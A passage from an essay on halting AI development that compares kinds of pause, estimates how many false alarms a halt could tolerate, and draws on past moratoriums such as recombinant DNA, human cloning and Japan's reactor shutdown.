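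Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. He thinks the least dangerous is for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no enforcers and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more risk of bureaucracy, military control and abuse. A worldwide prohibition deals best with rivals but is the most likely to become permanent, since there would be nowhere left to continue the work. He also mentions a modest alternative in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

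In June, an American order took two of Anthropic's models offline on doubtful legal grounds, which shows that abuse of the power to halt AI is a practical concern even without a treaty. Court review, published reasons and expiry dates would make that power safer but somewhat slower to use.

To judge how a halt would affect the risk of tyranny, we also need to estimate that risk without a halt. The first company or government to control a superintelligence might have more power over other people than any inspector enforcing a halt. Belrose weighs a halt only against the risk of misalignment, which leaves out the risk of tyranny without a halt, a risk that a halt might reduce.

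### False alarms

People might halt development because of a danger that turns out not to exist. Nolan reports that on the weekend before Anthropic announced its delay, rumours spread that the company had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Anthropic didn't confirm the rumours, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken, so a government that ordered a halt that Sunday might have acted on a false report.

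The break-even calculation gives a rough limit on how many false alarms are tolerable. If superintelligence would have been safe, a year's delay loses 62 million lives out of 8.2 billion, equivalent to about 0.8 percentage points of risk. If a year's halt after a real warning lowers the risk by 10 points, halting is worthwhile as long as at least one warning in 13 is real. Shorter halts lose fewer lives when the alarm is false. A government can halt development for a month to investigate a rumour and resume if it is unfounded.

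That calculation leaves out credibility. Bostrom fears that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. He also thinks that people who call for a pause and don't get one will lose credibility if no disaster follows. But the fears behind the recombinant DNA moratorium proved largely unfounded, and biologists were still willing to give up work on mirror life fifty years later. The moratorium had lasted only eight months, and biologists relaxed the rules when the evidence changed.

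It may be hard to tell afterwards whether an AI alarm was false. If people stop before a dangerous system exists and then fix the fault, no catastrophe happens, but none would have happened if there had been no danger either. Investigators can reduce the doubt by publishing what they found in the system that caused the alarm.

### Is a long halt harder to keep?

Each year of a halt tends to achieve less than the one before. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points and the tenth by about 0.8, which is close to the break-even for people alive today. Someone who counts only existing people and someone who counts future generations could both support the halt for those ten years. After that, the first should want to end it, while the second might want to continue for decades.

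Political pressure to end a halt may not rise and fall with the halt's total cost. The people who lose most at the start are few, rich and well organised. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres has a strong reason to lobby for an early restart. Patients who might have benefited from better medicine don't know who they are, so they can't easily lobby for one. The pressure is therefore probably strongest in the first few years, while the companies still have their staff, hardware and debts. Much of it will disappear if they go bankrupt or find other uses for their data centres.

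Japan kept most of its reactors off long after the costs were obvious. It ran without nuclear power for nearly two years from September 2013, and by the end of 2024 operators had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the Fukushima accident. Public opinion turned towards restarting reactors only after energy prices jumped in 2022. The shutdown lasted because people vividly feared another accident and the cost of keeping reactors off was spread thinly across everyone's electricity bills.

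Scientists and governments ended past moratoriums on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research within a few years, but many countries turned their early restrictions on human cloning into lasting bans. Bostrom worries that a brief halt to AI development could also become permanent, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He thinks this is more likely if the halt grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it as a technical measure. This is a problem for campaigners, because they may need a popular movement to get a halt at all.
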